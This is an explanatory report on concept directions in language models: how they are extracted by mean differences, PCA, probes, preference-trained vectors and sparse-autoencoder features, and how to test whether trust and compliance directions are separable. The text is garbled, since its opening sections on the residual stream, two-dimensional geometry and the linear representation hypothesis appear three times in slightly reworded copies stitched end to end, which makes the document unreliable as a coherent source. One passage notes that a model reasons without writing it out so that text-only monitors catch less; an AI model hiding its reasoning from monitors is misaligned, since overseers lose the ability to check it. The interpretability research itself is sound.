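# Concept directions in language models: how they are extracted, and how to test whether they are causally separable

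## What is a concept direction, and what does steering with one do?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers propose as the model's encoding of one concept, such as honesty, refusal or trust in the user. Researchers measure how far an activation points along the direction to judge whether the concept is present. They also change what the model writes by adding the direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs, which is called activation steering. It is part of the wider field of representation engineering, which *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines as manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept. The survey draws on more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the year before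 it.

### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a large model, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it to the old, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* sets out in equations that amount to this:

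h(after) = h(before) + output of the attention or MLP part

The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Its value on a particular input is an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts h into probabilities for the next token.

For years, the evidence seemed to rule out the simplest way for a model to store concepts, which is to give each one its own neuron (a single unit inside an MLP). Anthropic (2023) judged neurons a poor unit for human understanding of a network, and one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. A network with more concepts than neurons could therefore represent each concept as a direction across many neurons, with slight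 interference between them.

Researchers reopened this question in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into interpretable features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence and that most neurons are understandable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The question is still unsettled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs on each token to predict almost as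 well as it does with all of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons.

This dispute about MLP neurons does little to undermine concept directions, because those are in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, holds that models represent extra features as almost orthogonal directions in the residual stream, even if their neurons are not in superposition. Even such a neuron writes along a direction, since each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. It is still an open question which directions are the natural ones.

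### The geometry in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two entries, the current activation is h = (2, 1), and the direction for some concept is v = (0.6, 0.8).

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of v is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so v is a unit vector. The length of h is √5, about 2.24. The dot product h·v multiplies matching entries and adds the results, giving 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Since v has length 1, this is also how far h extends in the direction of v. The projection of h onto v is the part of h that lies along v, here 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to v, so its dot product with v is zero.

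Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, here 2 / (2.24 × 1) ≈ 0.89, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling the activation to (4, 2) doubles its dot product with v to 4 but leaves the cosine unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to vectors with thousands of entries.

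### The linear representation hypothesis

These operations tell us about concepts only if models store concepts in a suitable form. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they do, with high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* gives the compact version, in which an activation is a weighted sum of unit vectors, one for each feature (*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls "features" what this report calls concepts):

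x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

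## What is a concept direction, and what does steering with one do?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers propose as the model's encoding of one concept, such as honesty, refusal or trust in the user. Researchers measure how far an activation points along the direction to judge whether the concept is present. They also add the direction to the activations, or remove it, while the model runs, which changes what the model writes. This is called activation steering. It belongs to a wider field, representation engineering, which *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines as manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept. The survey draws on more than 130 papers, over 100 of which had appeared in the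 year before it.

### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a large model, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it to the old, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* sets out in equations that amount to this:

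h(after) = h(before) + output of the attention or MLP part

The residual stream is the running total at each token position. Its value on a particular input is called an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts h into probabilities for the next token.

For years, the evidence seemed to rule out the simplest way for a language model to store a concept, which is to give it its own neuron (one unit inside an MLP). Anthropic (2023) judged neurons a poor unit for human understanding, and one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons,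 though the concepts would interfere with one another slightly.

Researchers reopened the question in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into interpretable pieces. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence and that most neurons are understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But even if most neurons are understandable, a model may still need many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many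 neurons a model must keep on each token to predict almost as well as before. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold.

This dispute undermines concept directions less than one might expect, because the directions are in the residual stream and the neurons are in the MLPs. Linsefors (2026) says in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models pack extra features into the residual stream as almost orthogonal directions, even though their neurons need no such packing. A clean neuron also writes along a direction, since each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). It is still unclear which directions are the natural ones.

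### The geometry in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two entries, the current activation is h = (2, 1), and a concept's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8).

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For v this is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, which makes v a unit vector, and for h it is √5, about 2.24. The dot product h·v multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Because v has length 1, the dot product is also how far h extends along v. The projection of h onto v is the part of h that lies along v, here 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v, so its dot product with v is zero.

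Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, which here gives 2 / (2.24 × 1) ≈ 0.89. It therefore depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors, and −1 for opposite ones. An activation twice as long, (4, 2), has a dot product of 4 with v but the same cosine similarity. The same arithmetic applies to vectors with thousands of entries.

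### The linear representation hypothesis

Whether this geometry has anything to do with concepts depends on how models store them. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they store high-level concepts as directions. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a compact version, in which an activation is a weighted sum of unit vectors, one for each "feature", the usual word in this literature for a property that a model represents:

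x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), split the linear representation hypothesis into two parts. Composition as addition means that a model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors. For example, it represents informal feedback as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style. Intensity as scaling means that a concept's vector is longer when the concept is more strongly present, or when the model is more confident that it is present. A text that is only probably about Monday should produce a shorter Monday vector than a text that names the day.

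The two-dimensional example fits this scheme. Let u = (0.8, −0.6) be the direction of a second concept, orthogonal to v. Then h = (2, 1) equals 2v + u, so the first concept has intensity 2 and the second has intensity 1. Because u and v are orthogonal, the dot products h·v and h·u recover those two intensities. If u and v were not orthogonal, each dot product would also include a contribution from the other concept.

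Olah distinguished this kind of linearity from the claim that every concept is a single line. Days of the week, for instance, can form a ring that needs more than one dimension. Each point on the ring still has its own direction, so interpretability research could continue with little change, whereas much of it would have to start again if adding and scaling failed. Some researchers also distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. Work on a single concept needs only the weak form, as long as it holds for that concept. Even this is an approximation to test case by case. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built steering vectors that violate both of Olah's conditions in ordinary language models.

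### Reading, writing and removing

To read a concept, a researcher computes h·v without changing anything in the model. In the example, the reading is 2. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three LLaMA-2 chat models averaged 32% correct when scored in the standard way, by the probability each model gave to the answer choices. Classifying the answers by their readings along a truthfulness direction raised the average to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to derive the direction, so the activations held information that the models' answers did not express.

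Such readings have become more important in practice. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written text can catch less.

To write a concept, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. With α = 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.8, 3.4), and its reading along v rises from 2 to 5. With α = −3, it becomes (0.2, −1.4), and the reading falls to −1. The part at right angles to v, (0.8, −0.6), does not change in either case.

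That result holds only at the layer where the researcher makes the change. Every later layer computes its own contribution from the altered vector, and those computations are not linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the final activation is therefore not simply the old one plus v, or the old one plus some simple function of v. This means the additive design of the residual stream does not guarantee that steering will have the intended effect. Experiments show that it often does, but researchers have to test each new vector.

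Directional ablation removes a concept from an activation h by subtracting h's projection onto v, which gives h − v̂v̂ᵀh. Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and v̂ᵀh is the dot product of v̂ and h. In the example, the result is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero. The amount subtracted depends on the activation, so ablation also brings the reading of a second activation, (4, 2), to zero. Subtracting a fixed 2v from each would bring the reading of (2, 1) to zero but leave (4, 2) with a reading of 2.

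Other interventions also let the strength vary with the activation. In 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra edited some of the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and made it much better at mathematics, mainly by stopping it from getting stuck in loops. ZhiW (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to steering. It pushes activations along one fixed direction by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation. The direction is built from pairs of short texts with and without repetition.

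Zou and colleagues point out that a direction that is good for reading a concept may be useless for controlling it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proved that linear probes, the classifiers researchers train to read concepts, and steering vectors correspond to separate formal notions of linear representation. They had to replace the ordinary dot product with one suited to the structure of language to unify the two notions.

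### Where the method came from

The idea of a concept direction is older than today's language models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), a paper on assigning a vector to each word, describes the best-known example. Subtracting the vector for Man from the vector for King and adding the vector for Woman gives a vector closest to the one for Queen.

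## What is a concept direction, and what does steering with one do?

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a language model's internal activations that researchers propose as the model's encoding of one concept, such as honesty, refusal or trust in the user. Researchers measure how far an activation points along the direction to judge whether the concept is present. In activation steering, they add the direction to the activations, or remove it, while the model runs, which changes what the model writes. Activation steering is part of representation engineering, which *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines as manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept. The survey draws on more than 130 papers, over 100 of which had appeared in the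 year before it.

### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a large model, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it to the old, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* sets out in equations that amount to this:

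h(after) = h(before) + output of the attention or MLP part

The residual stream is the running total at each token position. Its value on a particular input is an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts h into probabilities for the next token.

For years, the evidence seemed to rule out the simplest way a language model could store a concept, which is to give it its own neuron (one unit inside an MLP). Anthropic (2023) judged the neuron a poor unit for human understanding, and one famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A network with more concepts than neurons could therefore give each concept a direction that runs across many neurons, though the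 concepts would interfere with one another slightly.

Researchers reopened the question in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into interpretable pieces. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence and that most neurons are understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) then found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a model may still need many neurons at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep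 on each token to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed rose about twentyfold.

The dispute over superposition in MLP neurons has less bearing on concept directions, because these are directions in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, holds that models pack extra features into the residual stream as almost orthogonal directions, but not into their neurons. Even a neuron that represents a single concept writes a direction to the residual stream, because each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). It is still unclear which directions are the natural ones.

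### The geometry in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two entries, the current activation is h = (2, 1), and the direction for some concept is v = (0.6, 0.8).

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For v this is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so v is a unit vector, and for h it is √5, about 2.24. The dot product h·v multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Because v has length 1, the dot product is also how far h extends along v. The projection of h onto v is the part of h that lies along v, here 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to v, so its dot product with v is zero.

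Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, which here gives 2 / (2.24 × 1) ≈ 0.89. It therefore measures only the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling the activation to (4, 2) doubles its dot product with v to 4 but leaves the cosine unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to vectors with thousands of entries.

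### The linear representation hypothesis

Whether this geometry has anything to do with concepts depends on how models store them. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that they store high-level concepts as directions. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a compact version, in which an activation is a weighted sum of unit vectors, one for each "feature", the usual word in this literature for a property that a model represents:

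x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), split the hypothesis into two parts. The first, composition as addition, is that a model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors. For example, it represents informal feedback as the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style. The second, intensity as scaling, is that the length of a concept's vector reflects how strongly the concept is present, or how confident the model is that it is present. A text that is probably about Monday should produce a shorter Monday vector than a text that names the day.

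In the two-dimensional example, let u = (0.8, −0.6) be the direction of another concept, orthogonal to v. Then h = (2, 1) equals 2v + 1u, so it contains v's concept at intensity 2 and u's at intensity 1. Because u and v are orthogonal, the dot products h·v and h·u equal these intensities. If u and v were not orthogonal, each dot product would also depend on the other concept's intensity.

Olah distinguished this kind of linearity from the idea that every concept is a single line. The days of the week, for instance, can form a ring, which takes more than one dimension. Each point on such a shape still has its own direction, and interpretability research could continue with little change, whereas much of it would have to start again if adding and scaling failed. Researchers also distinguish a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. Work on a single concept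 needs only the weak form, provided it holds for that concept. This still needs testing case by case. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built steering vectors that violate both of Olah's conditions in common language models.

### Reading, writing and removing

To read a concept, a researcher computes h·v without altering the model. In the example the reading is 2. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three LLaMA-2 chat models averaged 32% correct under standard scoring, which uses the probability each model gives to the answer choices. When the researchers instead classified the answers by their readings along a truthfulness direction, the average rose to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to derive the direction, so the activations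 held information that the models' answers did not reflect.

Such readings have become more important in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring the written text can catch less.

To steer with v, the researcher adds αv to the activation h, where the number α sets the strength. With α = 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.8, 3.4), and its reading along v rises from 2 to 5. With α = −3, it becomes (0.2, −1.4), and the reading falls from 2 to −1. The part of the activation at right angles to v does not change in either case.

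That result holds only at the layer where the researcher makes the change. Every later layer computes its own contribution from the altered vector, and those computations are not linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the final activation is therefore neither the old one plus v nor the old one plus some simple function of v. So the additive design of the residual stream does not guarantee that steering will have the intended effect. Experiments show that it often does, but each new vector has to be tested.

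Directional ablation removes a concept by subtracting the activation's projection onto v, which gives h − v̂v̂ᵀh. Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and v̂ᵀh is the dot product of v̂ and h. In the example, (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero. Subtracting a fixed 2v also brings the reading of (2, 1) to zero, but it leaves (4, 2) with a reading of 2. Ablation brings both to zero because the amount it subtracts depends on the activation.

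The strength of steering can also vary in this way. In 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra rewrote some of the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and improved its mathematics by making it less prone to getting stuck in loops. ZhiW (2026) showed in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to steering along one fixed direction. Astra built this direction from pairs of short texts with and without repetition. The edit pushes activations along it by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation.

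A direction that detects a concept accurately may not work well for steering. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) proves that linear probes, which are classifiers trained to detect concepts, and steering vectors correspond to separate formal notions of linear representation. The paper unifies these notions by replacing the ordinary dot product with an inner product that respects the structure of language. The angle between two concept directions therefore depends on which inner product is used.

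### Where the method came from

The idea of a concept direction predates today's language models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), a paper on assigning a vector to each word, recounts the best-known example. Subtracting the vector for Man from the vector for King and adding the vector for Woman gives a vector whose nearest word is Queen. In this example, the difference between two word vectors acts as a direction with its own meaning.

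In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied the same subtraction to the activations of a running language model. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), they recorded the activations for a single pair of texts, "Love" and "Hate", and used the difference between them as a vector to shift the sentiment of the model's output and make it less toxic. They obtained this vector without gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search that could also have produced one.

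Later that year, Zou and colleagues coined the term "representation engineering" and divided the work into two tasks, reading and control. They drew on a debate in neuroscience over whether thought is explained by connections between individual neurons or by patterns of activity across whole populations of them. They took the population view and looked for directions for honesty, power-seeking, emotion and many other concepts. They also warned that successful reading is evidence only of correlation, and that a causal claim requires intervention.

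### Trust or compliance?

Their warning matters most when two concepts usually occur together, as trust in the user and compliance do. Trust here means the model's willingness to rely on a user's unverifiable claims or good intent, and compliance means doing what a request asks. A model can have one without the other. It might believe that a user is a teacher and still decline to share pupils' private records, or doubt that a user is a pilot and still give them a pasta recipe. But a user who seems trustworthy usually gets help. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would yield.

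Suppose a researcher looks for a trust direction by comparing activations for trusted users with activations for distrusted ones. Let the first entry of a two-dimensional activation stand for trust and the second for compliance. If the trusted users in the sample also get more help, the difference between the groups might be (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, this is (0.6, 0.8), the v of the earlier example. The researcher would label it "trust", but its cosine similarity is 0.6 with trust and 0.8 with compliance. Adding 3v would raise trust by 1.8 and compliance by 2.4. Collecting more examples of the same kind would not help, because trust and compliance would rise and fall together in those too.

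Any direction labeled "trust" raises three questions. The first is whether its readings on new inputs predict the model's trust in the user. The second is whether it has a causal effect, meaning that adding or removing it changes how much the model relies on the user's claims. The third is whether it is separable from compliance, meaning that one intervention can change trust while compliance stays fixed, and another can change compliance while trust stays fixed.

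## How is a direction extracted from a model?

Researchers extract concept directions in several ways, and two methods can give noticeably different vectors for the same concept from the same data. In most methods, researchers write examples that differ in the concept, run the model on them, record its activations, compute a vector from them, and test the vector on held-out examples.

### From contrast pairs to a tested vector

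A contrast pair is two inputs or replies that differ, ideally, only in the target concept. Suppose a user says they have backed up their files and asks how to reinstall their operating system. One reply accepts the claim and gives the steps. The other gives the same steps but first asks the user to check that the backup works. Both replies comply, so they differ mainly in trust, but the second is also longer, and the extracted vector will reflect any extra difference like this.

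*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses pairs made of one shared prompt and two replies. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) had a model answer 100 questions twice for each of 100 concepts, once as written and once with an added instruction to express the concept, and then dropped the cases in which the model refused. Zou and colleagues varied the prompt instead. For a concept such as truthfulness, they used a template to ask the model how much truthfulness each text contained. For a process such as lying, they paired a prompt that called for it with a reference prompt that did not.

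Synthetic examples can work better than realistic ones. ZhiW found that the short synthetic texts used to extract GPT-6 Astra's direction against repetition worked substantially better than the small model's own outputs.

A model has a separate activation for every token at every layer, so researchers must also choose which tokens and layers to record. By default, Zou and colleagues used the last token before the model's answer. For processes, they used every token of the reply, because the model has to keep carrying out the process as it writes. The token that names the concept can also give high-quality readings. In a test of how well models judge the pleasantness of situations, readings from the word "happiness" in the question were highly accurate in the middle layers, and readings from the last token were highly accurate in the middle and later layers.

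Researchers can also compute one candidate vector for each layer and token position and then choose among them, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes. Testing every candidate by steering is slow. *Sweep Less, Steer More* therefore uses the discriminability index d′, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* had applied to steering vectors:

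d′ = (mean reading of positive examples − mean reading of negative examples) / typical spread of readings within each group

Researchers can compute the index at every layer from activations they have already recorded, without running the model again. But they compute it on the same examples that produced the vector, so it overstates how good the vector is.

The last step is to test the direction on new examples. Researchers usually measure how well the direction detects the concept with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. To test steering, they add the vector while the model answers new prompts and then rate the answers. If they use these results to choose the layer or the strength, they need another set of examples for the final score.

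### Difference in means

The simplest estimator subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for activations on positive examples and h⁻ for activations on negative ones. When the examples come in pairs, the difference between the two means equals the average of the paired differences. If one pair differs by (3, 1) and another by (3, −1), the average is (3, 0). The second entry cancels out because it varied between pairs with no consistent link to the concept.

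*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which steers a neural network that generates particle-physics data, calls this method the most common way to build a steering vector in language models. It describes the vector as the direction along which the two groups' means are farthest apart. It also notes that, because the method uses only means, individual pairs can respond strongly along the direction and still cancel out in the average.

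### Principal components of paired differences

Zou and colleagues (2023) mainly used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They called their procedure linear artificial tomography (LAT). If d is the difference between the activations in a pair, the method chooses

w = the unit vector for which w·d has the largest variance across pairs

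PCA subtracts the mean of the differences before finding the direction of greatest variance, so it can remove the concept direction if all the differences share it. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the mean (3, 0). Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA would return (0, 1), which is unrelated to the concept. For processes such as lying, Zou and colleagues avoided this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The differences in the example then become (3, 1) and (−3, 1), with mean (0, 1). Subtracting the mean now leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so PCA returns the concept direction, (1, 0).

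PCA does not require labels showing which member of a pair has the concept. For concepts, Zou and colleagues applied it to the differences between unlabelled examples and found that 5 to 128 examples were typically enough. PCA does not determine whether the concept increases along v or −v, so they still needed a few labelled examples to fix the sign, and they also used these to pick the layer. The method works best when the two members of a pair differ only in the concept. If they differ more in topic, the direction of greatest variance may represent topic instead.

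### Probes, and why they disagree with the mean difference

Researchers train a linear probe on activations with known labels. In logistic regression, the probe turns an activation into a probability p that the concept is present:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average of this loss, in which the label y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent:

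loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is small when p is close to the correct label and grows quickly as p approaches the wrong label. After training, researchers can use w as a direction. For instance, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) derives both a mean difference and a probe vector from 50 positive and 50 negative samples and steers with each.

The two vectors differ whenever the entries of an activation vary together for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept raises the first entry by 1 on average and does not change the second. The mean difference is then Δμ = (1, 0). Suppose also that, within each group, both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. An example that is high on the first entry is therefore usually high on the second as well, perhaps because both respond to the length of the text. The covariance matrix is

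Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

If both groups follow a normal distribution with this covariance, the optimal linear classifier has the weights

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1 / 0.36) × (1, −0.8) ≈ (2.78, −2.22)

The length of Σ⁻¹Δμ is about 3.56, so its cosine similarity with Δμ is 2.78 / 3.56 ≈ 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. The second entry carries no information about the concept, but it shows how much of the first entry comes from text length, and the negative weight on it subtracts that part. With equally large groups, a classifier that uses Δμ gets 69% of cases right, and one that uses Σ⁻¹Δμ gets 80%.

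The same negative weight makes the probe's vector worse for steering. Scaled to length 1, the vector is about (0.78, −0.62). Adding it lowers the second entry by 0.62, although the concept never changes that entry, and produces a combination of values that rarely occurs in the data. The mean difference, (1, 0), describes what changes when the concept is present, so adding it moves the average activation without the concept exactly to the average activation with it. The probe is still better for detecting the concept.

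*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* illustrates an extreme version, in which the two groups overlap considerably along the mean-difference line even though a linear classifier separates them fairly well. The disagreement also matters when comparing concepts, because in the example two vectors for the same concept, from the same dataset, have a cosine similarity of 0.78. A similar cosine between a trust probe and a compliance mean difference would therefore not show that the model treats trust and compliance as different.

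### Vectors trained on the model's outputs

The estimators so far use activations alone and ignore what the model writes. Researchers can instead start with an arbitrary vector, add it while the model runs, measure how the output changes, and improve the vector step by step with gradient descent. The simplest version looks for the vector v that makes a set of positive replies most probable:

maximise the sum of log P(next token of the reply | prompt, earlier tokens, h + v)

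This objective rewards anything that makes the positive replies more likely, including features that have nothing to do with the concept, such as their length or format. Preference methods reduce the problem by using contrast pairs. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains one vector to promote a behaviour when added and to suppress it when subtracted. For a reply r⁺ that shows the behaviour and a reply r⁻ that shows its opposite, the loss is

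loss = −log σ( dβ log[P(r⁺ | h + dv) / P(r⁺ | h)] − dβ log[P(r⁻ | h + dv) / P(r⁻ | h)] )

The first ratio compares the probability of r⁺ with and without steering, so its logarithm is positive if steering makes r⁺ more likely. The second ratio does the same for r⁻. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first means that making both replies more likely does not in itself lower the loss. Each training step sets d to +1 or −1 at random, which determines whether the vector is added or subtracted. Setting d to −1 also reverses the sign of both terms, so the loss is then lower if subtracting the vector makes r⁻ more likely relative to r⁺. The constant β sets how much a given change in probability affects the loss. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and −log turns that into a loss.

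Suppose β = 1 and adding v raises the log-probability of r⁺ by 2 and lowers that of r⁻ by 1. The total is 2 − (−1) = 3, and the loss is −log σ(3), about 0.05. A vector with no effect would have a total of 0 and a loss of about 0.69. If subtracting v has the reverse effect, the total for d = −1 is also 3.

A direction can be trained on very little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* found that vectors trained on one example could affect behaviours such as refusing requests and inventing false information across many inputs. However, training requires computation and tuning. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) used 72 tuning runs for each combination of method and training objective on the Gemma 2 models, and 168 on the larger Gemma 3 models.

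A trained vector is also harder to interpret. Training optimizes only for a change in output, and the vector may produce that change without resembling anything the model computes on ordinary text. For example, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths.

### Sparse-autoencoder features and single neurons

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions without a contrast set. Each feature that an SAE learns has one vector for reading and another for writing:

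reading = f(h·w_enc + b)
h ≈ sum over all features of (reading × w_dec), plus a constant

The function f sets weak readings to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. Researchers detect a concept with a feature's encoder vector, w_enc, and steer with its decoder vector, w_dec. To find a feature for trust, they would search the features' automatically written descriptions or look for the feature whose readings best separate labelled examples.

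An MLP neuron has the same structure, and nobody has to train it. Its input weights determine when it activates, and its output vector is the fixed vector that it writes to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" for this reason. To steer with a neuron, a researcher bypasses the gate and adds the output vector u regardless of context:

h(after) = h(before) ± α r u / ‖u‖

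Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so α gives the size of the push relative to the model's normal activity. The *Neuron Persona Library* uses this formula to push each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B up and down, and records how the model answers when asked who it is. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The library covers only this question, and an AI model assigned all the labels. Of 580 clear cases rerun under three computing set-ups, 536 gave the same result.

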